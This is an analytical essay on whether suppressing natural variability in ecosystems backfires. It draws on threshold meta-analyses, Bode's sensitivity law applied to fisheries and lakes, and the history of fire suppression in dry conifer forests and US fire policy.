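The critics' examples have the same defect. People remember the screwworm campaign because it worked so well, just as they remember the German spruce forests because they failed. Neither famous successes nor famous failures show how often control ends badly.

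A fair sample would include decisions to control something regardless of how they turned out. For example, researchers could list every pest control programme that governments in North America began between 1950 and 1980, including those that petered out after three years and successful ones that no historian has studied. For each programme, researchers would look for a similar place where people controlled the pest less or not at all. They would record how much damage each shock did, what happened to the slow variables, and how much the agency spent on control and monitoring.

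Researchers would also have to account for programmes that have not failed yet. The screwworm barrier would have entered the sample as a success in 2015, but would look quite different in 2026. When some patients are still alive at the end of a medical study, researchers record how long each has survived so far, rather than counting them as cured, and estimate the risk of death over time. The same method could test whether a control programme's risk of serious failure rises the longer it goes without one, as the pathology predicts.

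Nobody appears to have assembled a sample like this. Doing so would be expensive, and many agencies never measured the slow variables.

In defence of Holling and Meffe, studying failures is a sensible way to discover how things fail. Engineers learn a lot from crashed aircraft without needing to know what share of flights crash.

### Whether thresholds are common enough

The theory is alarming largely because of thresholds. If ecosystems mostly decline gradually, a competent manager has a better chance of noticing the decline and correcting it. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) reports a search for thresholds in 24 meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same question. The meta-analyses measured how whole communities or ecosystems responded to pressures such as fertiliser, warming, fishing and land-use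 change. They provided 36 cases with 4,601 measured effects, all from field experiments and observations that other researchers had mostly made for different purposes.

Each effect is the logarithm of the ratio of a measurement at a disturbed site to the same measurement at an undisturbed one. If a fertilised plot grows twice as much plant matter as an unfertilised plot, the effect is the logarithm of 2, and if both grow the same amount, it is zero. Hillebrand and colleagues ordered the effects in each case by the strength of the pressure and ran three tests.

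| Test | What a threshold should produce | Result in the 36 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Do responses change as the pressure rises? | A change, though a gradual response would produce one too | Yes in 23 |
| Does the spread of responses change? | A wider spread, once some ecosystems have crossed and others have not | Yes in 8, of which only 3 fitted a threshold |
| Do responses fall into separate clusters? | Two or more clusters, for ecosystems in different states | None |

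When they combined all the cases, the spread widened only in the top 3.5 percent of the range of pressures. They called this a "sledgehammer effect", since a strong enough pressure will transform any ecosystem. Even very weak pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem process more than fivefold.

Hillebrand and colleagues also ran the tests on artificial data in which they had planted thresholds. The tests usually found them in clean data, but with moderate random noise the test for clusters lost almost all its power. The result of none out of 36 is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are absent. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that thresholds are too hard to detect to be a good basis for management. They also doubted that anyone could measure a safe operating space, the range of conditions within which a known threshold is unlikely to be crossed.

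Lade and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, replied that pooling data can hide real thresholds. Suppose one lake turns murky at a low level of nutrients and another at a high level. Each changes suddenly, but a graph of hundreds of such lakes shows a gradual slope. They pointed to databases of observed thresholds, including Walker and Meyers's. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists can make people more careful, even if nobody knows exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, people sharing a resource avoided a threshold they knew about.

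In their reply to Lade and colleagues (2021), Hillebrand and colleagues agreed that there is plenty of evidence for thresholds in particular places. But the selection problem arises here too, because a researcher who looks for a threshold and finds none will struggle to publish the result, so nobody knows what share of ecosystems the positive cases represent. They added that people in the experiments had been told about the threshold, whereas managers of real ecosystems rarely know whether there is one. Limits also tend to become targets. When scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, for instance, officials tend to set the quota near the top of it.

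The study has two limitations as evidence about the pathology. It looked mostly at what happens when people add a pressure, such as fertiliser or heat, rather than remove a natural disturbance. The experiments also rarely lasted longer than tens of generations of the organisms involved. That may be enough for algae, but for forests Holling's old complaint that the records are too short still applies. Hillebrand and colleagues objected that the idea of thresholds becomes untestable if its defenders can always ask for more time. Defenders can meet this objection by naming the slow variable and saying beforehand how many years it needs.

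The study weakens the idea that an ecosystem looks fine until it suddenly collapses. But it gives less support to a manager who plans to control everything precisely, because responses varied so much even under weak pressure. Neither side's evidence justifies much trust in an exact safe limit.

### Why less control is not a cure

Cox thought the pathology does not support the "inverse theory" that some readers draw from it, in which private or local management with many goals and little control or simplification would work well. Taken to its limit, this arrangement would let everyone take what they liked, which leads back to the tragedy of the commons. Any form of governance involves some control, so the useful question is how much and what kind.

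Cox made the same point about simplification. An agency that tried to measure everything in a forest would run out of money before it finished. He cited research on irrigators in Colorado and a fishing community in the Dominican Republic to show that local users also get locked into bad practices. Even people who know their resource well can settle for treating symptoms. He noted that the factors that lock people into a bad practice overlap with those that make it hard for them to cooperate.

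As an example of private managers, Cox cited research on how farmers get locked into pest control strategies. He also noticed a paradox in schemes such as tradable fishing quotas. Their supporters present them as decentralised, but a central agency often promotes them, based on a simple story about how fishermen behave.

Holling and Meffe could reply that they never recommended leaving nature alone. They called for more flexible agencies, more self-reliant industries and a better-informed public. Cox's argument is therefore a stronger objection to some of their readers than to them. But it does count against their claim that further regulation cannot solve the problem. A regulation required Arizona's growers to plant refuges, and it helped preserve the variation that kept Bt cotton working.

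### A version that could be tested

A narrower thesis survives the objections. Suppressing a natural event makes later failures worse if the event used to limit some slow variable, nobody limits that variable by other means, and the suppression sometimes fails. Small fires used to burn up fuel, so putting them all out should be dangerous unless someone removes the fuel. Screwworms apparently limited no such variable, so eradicating them should carry much less of this risk, even if the barrier fails.

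To test this, researchers would first sort control programmes by whether the suppressed event had limited a slow variable. They would have to use only what ecologists knew when each programme began, so that a later disaster could not influence the sorting. They would then compare the damage from shocks of the same size after five, twenty or fifty years of control, again allowing for economic growth.

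If the thesis is right, damage should increase the longer control lasts only in programmes that let a slow variable build up, and planned burning, refuges or some other substitute should prevent most of the increase. If damage increases just as fast where nothing built up, or where managers used a good substitute, Holling and Meffe's broader suspicion of control would look justified. If damage does not increase even where a slow variable built up unchecked, the ecological half of the pathology is wrong.

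The institutional half needs its own test. It predicts that agencies spend less on monitoring the longer they go without trouble, even while the industries that depend on them grow. Researchers could settle this with budget records, without any ecological measurements.

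## Whether lower short-term variation must be paid for later

Quiet years can lead to a disaster when dead wood piles up in a forest. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design autopilots and thermostats, suggests this can also happen without fuel or any other slow variable. When engineers use feedback to reduce a machine's fluctuations over some timescales, the fluctuations usually grow over others. If ecosystems behave similarly, an agency that steadies a fishery from year to year might make it less steady over decades.

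### The variance spectrum

A variance spectrum shows how much of a system's fluctuation occurs at short periods and how much at long ones. If a fishery's catch goes up one year and down the next, and also drifts up and down over thirty years, its spectrum has peaks at two and thirty years. Annual measurements can't detect periods shorter than two years, because a fluctuation needs at least one high year and one low year.

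Scientists usually plot the spectrum against frequency, which is one divided by the period. On that scale, periods of two to four years take up half the range, and all longer periods take up the other half.

Fluctuation is "white" if every frequency has the same variance, as when each year's conditions are independent of the last year's. It is "red" if slow fluctuations account for more of the variance, so good years cluster together, as do bad ones. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, note that many ecological records are red. This matters because a fish stock may easily survive five bad years scattered among good ones, but not five in a row.

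### Bode's law

In 1945, the engineer Hendrik Bode published a limit on what feedback can achieve. Feedback here means that a manager watches the output and adjusts something in response. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give a version for systems that move in steps, such as years. It amounts to

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=\sum_i \ln|p_i|$$

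S(ω) is the factor by which control multiplies the size of a fluctuation at frequency ω. In these units, ω is close to 0 for very slow fluctuations and equals π for those with a two-year period. The right-hand side is zero for any system that would settle down by itself, so for such a system the logarithm of S averages zero over all frequencies. A manager who halves the fluctuations over half the frequency range therefore has to double them, on average, over the other half.

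In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published in 2003, Stein compared the logarithm of S to dirt. A control designer who digs a ditch at some frequencies has to pile up the dirt at others.

Under the law, the average logarithm stays constant but the variance can change, so tight control raises total variance much more than gentle control does. Suppose the shocks are white and a manager halves every fluctuation with a period of two to four years. If all the slower fluctuations grow by the same proportion to compensate, total variance more than doubles. If the manager instead reduces the same fluctuations by a tenth, total variance rises by only about 2 percent, so the law gives little reason to worry about mild smoothing.

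The law also doesn't require the added variation to occur over long periods. A manager can reduce slow fluctuations and accept larger ones from year to year. If a system has several outputs, the law limits them jointly, so a manager might also steady one output by letting another fluctuate more.

The law has conditions:

- The system must be linear, which means that a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect.
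- The system and the manager's rule must stay the same over time.
- The system must be stable once the manager controls it.
- The manager must react at least one step late, after the shock has already reached the output.

In the version for systems that change continuously, the average can fall below zero if the control loop still responds fairly strongly to very fast fluctuations, according to *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011).

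Reducing short-term variation need not increase variation at other timescales if a manager can act before a shock arrives. Suppose a grain merchant stores half of each year's surplus before it reaches the market, sells it the next year, and covers half of each shortfall from the same store. Two-year fluctuations in the supply disappear, very slow ones stay the same size, and total variance falls by half. No fluctuation grows, because the merchant acts before the shock reaches the market. Carpenter and colleagues describe variance in linear systems as changing timescale but never disappearing, but that can be true only of managers who have to wait for the shock to arrive.

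### Two ways to manage a catch

Suppose that weather and luck push a fishery's catch above or below normal by a random amount e(t) each year. These shocks are white and have a variance of 1. Fish processors dislike sudden changes, so the agency softens them. After a shock that raises the catch by 10 tonnes, it lets the next year's catch run 6 tonnes above normal instead of going straight back. The departure from the normal catch is then

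$$y(t)=e(t)+0.6\,e(t-1)$$

If the shocks alternate between 10 tonnes above normal and 10 below, a carry-over of 6 tonnes in the opposite direction partly offsets each one, so the catch moves only 4 tonnes from normal. Variance is proportional to the square of the deviation, so at the two-year period it falls to 0.16 of its old value. If the shocks instead stay at 10 tonnes above normal for many years, the catch settles 16 tonnes above normal, so variance at very long periods rises to 2.56 times its old value.

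The agency multiplies variance at frequency ω by 1.36 + 1.2 cos ω. Fluctuations with periods shorter than about 3.4 years shrink, and slower ones grow. The logarithm of this factor averages exactly zero, as Bode's law requires, which follows from an identity that Emami-Naeini and de Roover use in their proof. The factor itself averages 1.36, so total variance rises by 36 percent.

The processors still get what they wanted, because the variance of the change from one year to the next falls from 2 to 1.52. Someone who looked only at those changes would conclude that the policy had made the fishery steadier.

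Now suppose another agency lets the stock recover after a large catch. When a shock raises the catch by 10 tonnes, the agency sets the next year's catch 6 tonnes below normal, so the 0.6 in the formula becomes −0.6. The table compares both policies with having no control. The last row assumes the stock closes a tenth of the gap to its normal size each year.

| Variance | No control | Soften changes | Compensate for shocks |
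|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, at the two-year period | 1 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Catch, at very long periods | 1 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| Catch, in total | 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Change in catch from year to year | 2 | 1.52 | 3.92 |
| Fish stock, relative to no control | 1 | 2.44 | 0.28 |

The two policies obey the same law and produce the same total variance in the catch, but the one that softens changes makes the stock fluctuate much more, and the other makes it fluctuate much less. The stock is a slow variable, so it averages out quick ups and downs in the catch, but a run of large catches depletes it. If the stock has a threshold, the agency that softens changes is more likely to push the stock across it.

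Control can reduce total variance too, if the shocks are red. Suppose that without management, six tenths of each year's shock carries over to the next year, perhaps because droughts tend to last. An agency can predict the carry-over from past records and cancel it. Total variance then falls from 1.36 to 1, and variance at very long periods falls from 2.56 to 1, but variance at the two-year period rises from 0.16 to 1. The agency can't use past records to reduce total variance any further, because the rest of each shock is new.

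### When the system is unstable

The right-hand side of Bode's formula is more than zero if the system would run away from its target without control. Each p is the factor by which some departure from the target would multiply every year, and only values larger than 1 count. If a departure would double every year, the logarithm of S has to average ln 2 whatever controller is used. This means that the geometric mean of the output's fluctuations is twice that of the disturbances that reach it. The comparison is with the disturbances because an unstable system has no steady uncontrolled state.

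Stein's example was balancing a broomstick on the hand. A short stick falls over faster than a long one, and below a certain length people can't react quickly enough. He found the same problem in the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. The plane was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Bode's law implied that the control system would have to amplify disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75 over part of its frequency range, too much to meet the usual military safety margins. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the plane flew only after officials relaxed the specification.

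Many managed ecosystems are not unstable in this sense. A forest may be able to remain a forest without a fire service. But a pest population that an agency keeps small is unstable, because the survivors would multiply if control stopped. So is a fish stock that managers try to hold at a level from which it would otherwise recover or collapse.

Stein drew two further lessons about unstable systems. They need a controller that never fails, and even with one they are only locally stable, because every controller has limited power and a large enough shock will exceed it. In simulations of an X-29 controller, the aircraft responded proportionately to small commands. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands slightly larger than those made the aircraft go out of control.

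The screwworm barrier in Panama had a similar limit, since its single plant could not cover all of Central America. Bode's law doesn't describe this kind of failure, because the law applies to linear systems and a system is no longer linear once its controls reach their limit. But the failure does resemble the pathology, because in both cases control works almost perfectly before it fails.

### Three model ecosystems

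Carpenter and colleagues tested whether something like Bode's law holds in ecosystems with thresholds. They used three established models to compare outcomes when an imaginary manager did or did not reduce short-term variance. The manager made an adjustment each year based on a weighted average of past years.

The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus moves between the water and the mud on the lake bed. If less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters the lake each year, the water stays clear, so this range is the safe operating space. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between mud and water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms.

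The manager in this model runs a sewage plant and slightly raises or lowers its phosphorus discharge to counter recent shocks. This reduces variation in water quality at periods shorter than about six years and increases it at longer periods. The lake leaves the clear state at a lower phosphorus load than without the smoothing, and over thousands of simulated years it spends less time clear.

The second model is a fish population with two stable levels. As fishing increases, the upper level moves closer to an unstable balance point below it. Eventually the two meet and vanish, and the population falls to the lower level. Carpenter and colleagues tested two kinds of management in this model. In one, the manager smoothed the environmental shocks, which they admit is impossible in many real ecosystems. In the other, the manager watched the catch and adjusted it. Both made the catch steadier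 in the short term, but shifted its variation toward longer time scales and caused the population to collapse at a lower rate of fishing.

Smoothing the shocks is the only method that isolates the effect of timing, because adjusting the catch also slightly raised the average harvest. Heavier fishing may therefore explain part of the earlier collapse.

In the third model, grass and woody plants compete on a dry rangeland, which can settle into a mixture of the two or turn into woodland with no grass. The manager steadies the amount of grass by controlling the woody plants with fire, cutting or herbicide. Without smoothing, adding cattle reduced the grass gradually until it levelled off. When the manager reduced the short-term variance in grass, the grass collapsed at a lower density of cattle and woody plants took over.

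The manager can also do the reverse, controlling the woody plants so that the grass fluctuates less over long periods and more from year to year. When Carpenter and colleagues tried this, the grass remained plentiful at every cattle density they tested. They also tried whitening the shocks in the fish model, which made the catch vary more in the short term. They concluded that shifting variance towards short periods may make ecosystems more resilient.

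The managers who protected the rangeland intervened as deliberately as those who ruined it, but they targeted fluctuations of a different frequency. If the models are right, managers should control slow fluctuations and tolerate fast ones, which is more specific advice than Holling and Meffe's golden rule. Agencies would find it hard to follow, because ranchers and voters notice a bad year more readily than a gradual increase in thirty-year swings. Carpenter and colleagues expected such reluctance.

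### How far the models support the general claim

All three models have alternative stable states built into them, so they can't show how often smoothing would cause a collapse in nature. Hillebrand and colleagues had trouble finding thresholds in field data. In an ecosystem without a threshold, redder fluctuations would mean longer runs of good and bad years, which could be expensive but wouldn't push the ecosystem into another stable state.

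The managers in the models respond to past years, like the agency that softened changes in the catch, so it is not surprising that slow fluctuations grew. A manager who acted before the shock arrived, like the grain merchant, might avoid this. For example, a town could reduce fluctuations at many periods at once by building a pond that holds back phosphorus after every storm. The models show what happens when variance moves to long periods, but they don't show that every way of reducing short-term variation moves it there.

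Carpenter and colleagues described their models as a limited family and acknowledged that no theory for nonlinear systems is as complete and clear as Bode's law. But their table of consequences states that reducing variance at high frequencies "guarantees" an increase at low ones, which nobody has shown for ecosystems in general.

A weaker law covers some nonlinear systems. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, proved that if the control loop reacts at least one step late and has no advance information, the entropy rate of the output can't be lower than that of the shocks. The entropy rate roughly measures how unpredictable each new value is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. But this limit doesn't determine whether the fluctuations occur at short or long periods, or whether they cross a threshold,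 and a lake manager needs to know both.

*Should I stay or should I go?*, a 2019 study of how human foragers divide up land, modelled people who move between two habitats, letting one recover while they use the other. It reports a strong trade-off between reducing variance and keeping a large safe operating space. This extends the idea beyond Carpenter and colleagues' three cases, but the evidence still comes from a model rather than a field test.

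Ecologists could run a field test by giving each of a set of ponds the same total amount of phosphorus, in doses that vary by the same amount. Large doses would alternate with small ones in some ponds and come in runs in others. If the ponds with runs turned turbid at a lower average dose, the difference would be due to timing alone. Researchers could also check whether slow fluctuations made up a larger share of the variation in real catches after agencies began to steady them, although few records are long enough to measure fluctuations that take decades.

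A redder spectrum also differs from the mechanism Holling and Meffe described, because it doesn't require the ecosystem to lose anything or fuel to build up. If this mechanism also operates, an agency could keep every species and every slow variable in good condition and still cause a crisis by damping the wrong fluctuations.

### What advance information can buy

Bode's limit depends on the manager learning of a shock only when it arrives. Martins and colleagues analyzed a case with advance warning, in which the disturbance takes time to reach the system and a remote sensor meanwhile sends the controller a preview through a channel of limited capacity. They mention sight and hearing as natural examples, since an animal can use them to prepare for a collision.

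For random shocks that follow a bell curve, their result is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega\;\ge\;\sum_i\log_2|p_i|-C$$

This is Bode's law with one new term. C is the channel's capacity in bits per step, so for yearly data it is how much information about coming shocks the manager can receive each year. If C is zero, Bode's original limit applies. For a stable system, each bit of capacity allows the manager to halve fluctuations on average across all frequencies, without having to increase them at any frequency.

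For example, suppose the shocks are white and a forecast explains three quarters of their variance, which means it provides one bit of information a year. If the manager cancels the part of each shock that the forecast predicts, a quarter of the variance remains at every period. In this simple case, the share of variance that remains is the share the forecast doesn't explain.

Instability offsets some of the benefit of forecasting. If departures from the target would double every year if left alone, a manager who gets one bit of information a year from a forecast does only as well as the manager of a stable system with no forecast.

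The limit applies to any controller that doesn't get information about shocks earlier, however sophisticated it is. Martins and colleagues assumed a linear system for this part, but they allowed the controller to be nonlinear and to change over time. A more capable manager, whether a person or an AI, can therefore get closer to the limit by using existing records better, or lower the limit by learning about shocks earlier. Using records better may help a great deal if the present manager is far from the limit. Once a manager has learned all it can about the next shock from past data, applying more intelligence to the same data brings no further reduction.

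A forecast must also arrive early enough to act on. Martins and colleagues' limit does not depend on how much warning the manager gets, so it may be too optimistic when the warning is short. A sewage plant can hold back its discharge with a day's notice of a storm, but a rancher may need months to sell cattle before a drought. In *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015) derived a similar limit for information that arrives late, and concluded that such information plays a different role from a preview.

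Monitoring capacity also limits how well a manager can reduce variation. Martins and Dahleh (2011), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, considered a controller that receives measurements of the system itself through a limited channel. The more of that capacity it needs to stabilize an unstable system, the less it has left to reduce the effect of disturbances. An agency that cuts its surveys would therefore lose some ability to steady the ecosystem, even with excellent weather forecasts.

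Good forecasts weaken the argument from Bode's law, but not the argument about fuel. If an agency foresaw every lightning strike and put out every fire immediately, Bode's law would no longer imply larger fluctuations at other timescales, but dead wood would still pile up. The agency would benefit fully from its forecasts only if it used them to decide which fires to let burn.

### Familiar and novel shocks

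The limits above concern fluctuations in systems whose behaviour the manager knows. Managers also have to guess how fast fish reproduce or what next year's prices will be, and protecting against one wrong guess can leave them more exposed to another.

J. Marty Anderies, a mathematician who studies natural resources, and his colleagues explored this with robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work acceptably even if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. They applied it to a standard model of a fishery, in which the stock grows towards a maximum size and a fleet earns money by catching fish. The policy that earns the most when the model's numbers are all correct was very sensitive to errors in them. Policies that were less sensitive to biological errors, such as a wrong growth rate, were more sensitive to economic ones, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's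 *Dr. J. Marty Anderies on natural resource management* (2006). The same group's follow-up, *Confronting Management Challenges* (2011), reports that this trade-off is unavoidable in its framework.

These studies deal with numbers that the manager knows are uncertain. A shock that nobody has thought of is a harder problem, because nobody can design a policy for it. The physicist Jean Carlson and John Doyle, the control theorist who worked with Martins and Dahleh, expected carefully tuned systems to withstand the disturbances that shaped their design but to be fragile to rare or unforeseen ones. They called this pattern "highly optimized tolerance".

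For example, suppose a forest has two halves of 1,500 hectares each, and 90 percent of fires start in the western half and 10 percent in the eastern half. Firebreaks divide the forest into blocks, each fire burns only the block where it starts, and the owner can afford 20 blocks. The best plan is to make 15 blocks of 100 hectares in the west and 5 blocks of 300 hectares in the east, so that the average fire burns 120 hectares. If the owner ignored where fires tend to start and made 10 blocks in each half, the average fire would burn 150 hectares.

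If a new road in the east reversed the pattern, so that 90 percent of fires started there, the average fire would burn 280 hectares under the optimised plan but still 150 under the even one. The optimised plan therefore saves 30 hectares per fire while the old pattern holds, but burns 130 more than the even plan once it changes. Better calculation doesn't prevent that loss if it is based on the wrong fire locations. Whether the optimised plan is worth the risk depends on how likely the owner thinks a change is.

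The fragility here comes from committing limited resources to the expected pattern rather than from suppressing variation. Any competent manager commits resources this way to some extent, so the worry is more general than the pathology. It is also less damning, because a sensible owner might accept the risk.

Carpenter and colleagues mention two irrigation systems that seem to fit. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, farmers concentrated on valuable crops and became good at coping with swings in weather and prices. But their standardised farming made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. Farmers in Nepal's Pumpa system became well adapted to particular fluctuations in climate and water supply, but more vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in the arrangements for sharing water.

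The Australian example is not a clean case of the trade-off, because the farming itself created the new danger. Two cases also do not show that protection against familiar shocks always makes a system more vulnerable to novel ones. The forest owner faced a trade-off only because the number of blocks was fixed and the first plan used all of them as well as possible. An owner who had been wasting half the blocks could have reduced the damage from both familiar and novel fires.

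## Fire suppression

Dry conifer forest provides some of the best evidence for Holling and Meffe's theory. Frequent small fires used to limit the fuel there, and the fuel built up when people stopped those fires. As a result, putting out a fire today makes later fires harder to put out, which fire scientists call the fire paradox. The paradox is much weaker, or absent, in some other vegetation, including shrubland that burns fiercely.

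### How a forest that burned lightly came to burn severely

A fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's rings. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses scars from more than 1,200 trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of northern New Mexico. It counts a fire year as large if fire scarred trees at a tenth or more of the sites. Between 1508 and 1899, large fire years occurred about every three years, and the longest gap between them was 12 years.

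Most of these fires crept along the ground. They burned dead wood and killed small trees, but the big pines survived because they had thick bark and high branches. This left an open forest with grass underneath, which could carry the next mild fire. The forest then changed in five steps:

1. Fires stop. Livestock ate the grass that carried the flames, Indigenous burning ended, and crews put out new fires. After 1899, the Jemez had no significant fire until 1977, although about 20 large fire years would have occurred at the old rate.
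2. Fuel builds up. Needles and branches collect on the ground, and young trees that a fire would have killed fill the gaps between the old ones.
3. The young trees form a ladder. Flames on the ground can now reach their lower branches and climb into the crowns of the old trees.
4. A fire escapes in hot, dry, windy weather and kills the old trees over a wide area.
5. The forest may not come back. Conifer seeds rarely reach the middle of a large burned patch, so shrubs that resprout from their roots take over, and another fire can kill any young pines.

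The Las Conchas Fire of 2011 burned 61,000 hectares of the Jemez and destroyed the forest on 71 percent of that area. Since 1995, severe fire has removed forest from about a quarter of the landscape. Wion and colleagues regard the shrubland that has replaced it as an alternative stable state that could last for centuries. They may well be right, but nobody has observed these large patches for more than about thirty years.

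They also tested whether fires like these could have happened before. They repeatedly placed the severely burned patches of the past 30 years at random on the map. On average, the patches would have destroyed 38 percent of the fire-scar sites, and every arrangement would have destroyed at least one. They concluded that the old scarred trees could not have survived if fires like these had burned at any time in the previous five centuries.

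This test is somewhat biased, because researchers can collect scars only where old wood survived, and a patch that burned severely in 1650 might have left none. They could therefore miss a single severe episode, but not frequent, widespread severe fire. If severe fire had removed a random quarter of the forest every 30 years, only about 2 percent of the land would have escaped it for four centuries, and old scarred trees would be rare.

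Fire frequency had collapsed by about 1900, before the Forest Service was founded in 1905, so federal firefighters did not start this process. Suppression later helped to keep fire out, but the ranchers whose animals ate the grass were not trying to control fire. The Jemez is therefore only partly a case of command-and-control management.

### From the 10 a.m. rule to full suppression

In 1910, fires driven by exceptional winds burned 1.2 million hectares of Idaho and Montana in two days. According to *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes*, the United States responded with a policy of aggressive suppression. In May 1935, Forest Service chief Ferdinand Silcox made the policy stricter, calling for "fast, energetic and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" during possibly dangerous weather (Wyoming Public Media, 2025). Under his "10 a.m. policy", crews had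 to control each new fire by ten o'clock the next morning.

The policy history *Background and Scope* adds that, according to the ecological theory of the time, keeping fire out would make ecosystems more stable. In the short term, it did make them more stable in Holling's sense of the word.

By the 1960s, the cost of fire management was growing exponentially. The National Park Service decided in 1968 to let some natural fires burn, and the Forest Service made its first plan for fire in a wilderness in 1972, according to Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*. The Forest Service gave up the 10 a.m. policy in 1978, according to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters’ deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026). After a fire in Colorado killed 14 firefighters in 1994, the government reviewed its policy again, and by 2001 federal rules gave fire a natural role in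 managing land.

Practice changed much less than the rules. The four Interior Department agencies that fought fires still put out 98 percent of the fires they handled, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (2026). The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that federal suppression cost more than $2 billion in 2017, six times as much as in the 1990s.

In January 2026, the Trump administration merged the Interior Department's fire programmes into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. It also wanted to include the Forest Service's larger firefighting force, but Congress refused the funding and asked for a feasibility study, according to Boise State Public Radio's *As potentially significant season kicks off* (2026). In April, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told officials to start the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire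 the department managed, according to E&E News' *Burgum's wildfire mandate*. The U.S. Forest Service (2026) applied full suppression to every unplanned ignition in the national forests, and in the same letter described fire as a natural and necessary part of the landscape.

The older policy remains in the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), which repeats the 2001 principle that fire should, as nearly as possible, "be allowed to function in its natural ecological role". The head of the new service, Brian Fennessy, has not ruled out letting a fire burn. According to Richards (2026), in *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, Fennessy argued that firefighters should decide when that is appropriate, rather than the agencies that manage the land.

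By November, 21 people had died in wildland firefighting operations during the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump official warns US wildfire overhaul could lead to deaths, wrong decisions* (2026). Vicki Christiansen, a former Forest Service chief, told a panel that the orders to put fires out quickly may have contributed, according to KUNC's *Former top official raises policy concerns as busy, deadly fire season slows* (2026). The Forest Service replied that attacking fires quickly is the best way to keep them from becoming long and dangerous. Drought and extreme fire behaviour could also explain many of the deaths.

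This history only partly fits the institutional half of the pathology. People knew of the danger, since *Science* had published a warning about forest fuel by 1972, and the changes of the 1970s show that an agency can reconsider a failing policy. But the return to full suppression after decades of fuel buildup looks like lock-in, and so does the support it has from business. WTOP News reports that fire aviation companies pushed for the consolidation.

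The Forest Service may be right that a quick attack is the safest response to almost any single fire. A fire chief who lets a fire burn takes the blame if it reaches a town, while the fuel left by putting it out becomes a problem for someone else decades later. The policy can therefore harm the forest even when each decision to put out a fire is sensible.

Agencies could offset the harm by thinning the forest or burning it on purpose. In its 2026 fire memorandum, the Agriculture Department told the Forest Service to help remove barriers to planned burning, according to RFD-TV's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026). But in 2025 the service did 38 percent less work to reduce wildfire risk than its average for the previous four years, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Trump’s Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026).

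### Why the fires that remain are the worst ones

Suppression can make the average fire more severe even if no fuel builds up. Crews can usually put out a fire that starts on a cool, still day, but may be unable to stop one in a gale. The fires that escape them therefore burn mostly in extreme weather. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) called this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*.

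Kreider and colleagues measured it with a simulation in which no fire affected any later one, so suppression could not add fuel. In each run, the model generated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own starting day, winds and fuel moisture, and burned the same fires under five rules. Under one rule, crews never came. Under three others, they arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour. The one-hour rule, called Maximum, also had the strongest suppression of fires that escaped the first attack. Under the fifth rule, called "progressive", crews skipped the first attack and later fought intense fire harder than mild fire. The team repeated this at 25 levels of dryness in one set of runs and 25 levels of fuel in another, with 5 million simulated fires in each set.

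| Result | No suppression | Maximum | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire that burned severely, relative to no suppression | – | More than double | 15 to 17 percent lower |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Maximum suppression raised average fire severity by about as much as 102 years of modeled climate change. It also caused the largest 1 percent of fires to account for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent without suppression. The actual figure for the United States is 98 percent. Faster detection, including by AI, would move an agency closer to the Maximum rule.

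The direction of these results follows almost directly from the assumption that crews stop mild fires more easily than intense ones. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of the effect.

Suppression can raise the average severity of fires while reducing the area that burns severely. Suppose nine fires start in mild weather and one in a gale. Each mild fire would burn 100 hectares if left alone, 10 of them severely, and the fire in the gale burns 1,000 hectares, 500 of them severely. If nobody intervenes, 590 of 1,900 hectares burn severely, or 31 percent. If crews put out the mild fires as soon as they start, the severely burned area falls to 500 hectares, but that is 50 percent of the 1,000 hectares burned.

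Suppression also reduced the total burned area in Kreider and colleagues' model. That area then grew faster because it started so low, and because more fires exceeded the crews' abilities as conditions worsened. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, is more favourable to suppression. The strongest form of active firefighting it tested cut the burned area by up to 89 percent, even in a worsening climate.

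The suppression bias is therefore harmful mainly where mild fires would have been useful. In dry conifer forest, they would have burned fuel that now feeds the fires crews can't stop. Kreider and colleagues left this effect out of their model, so it may understate the total harm there.

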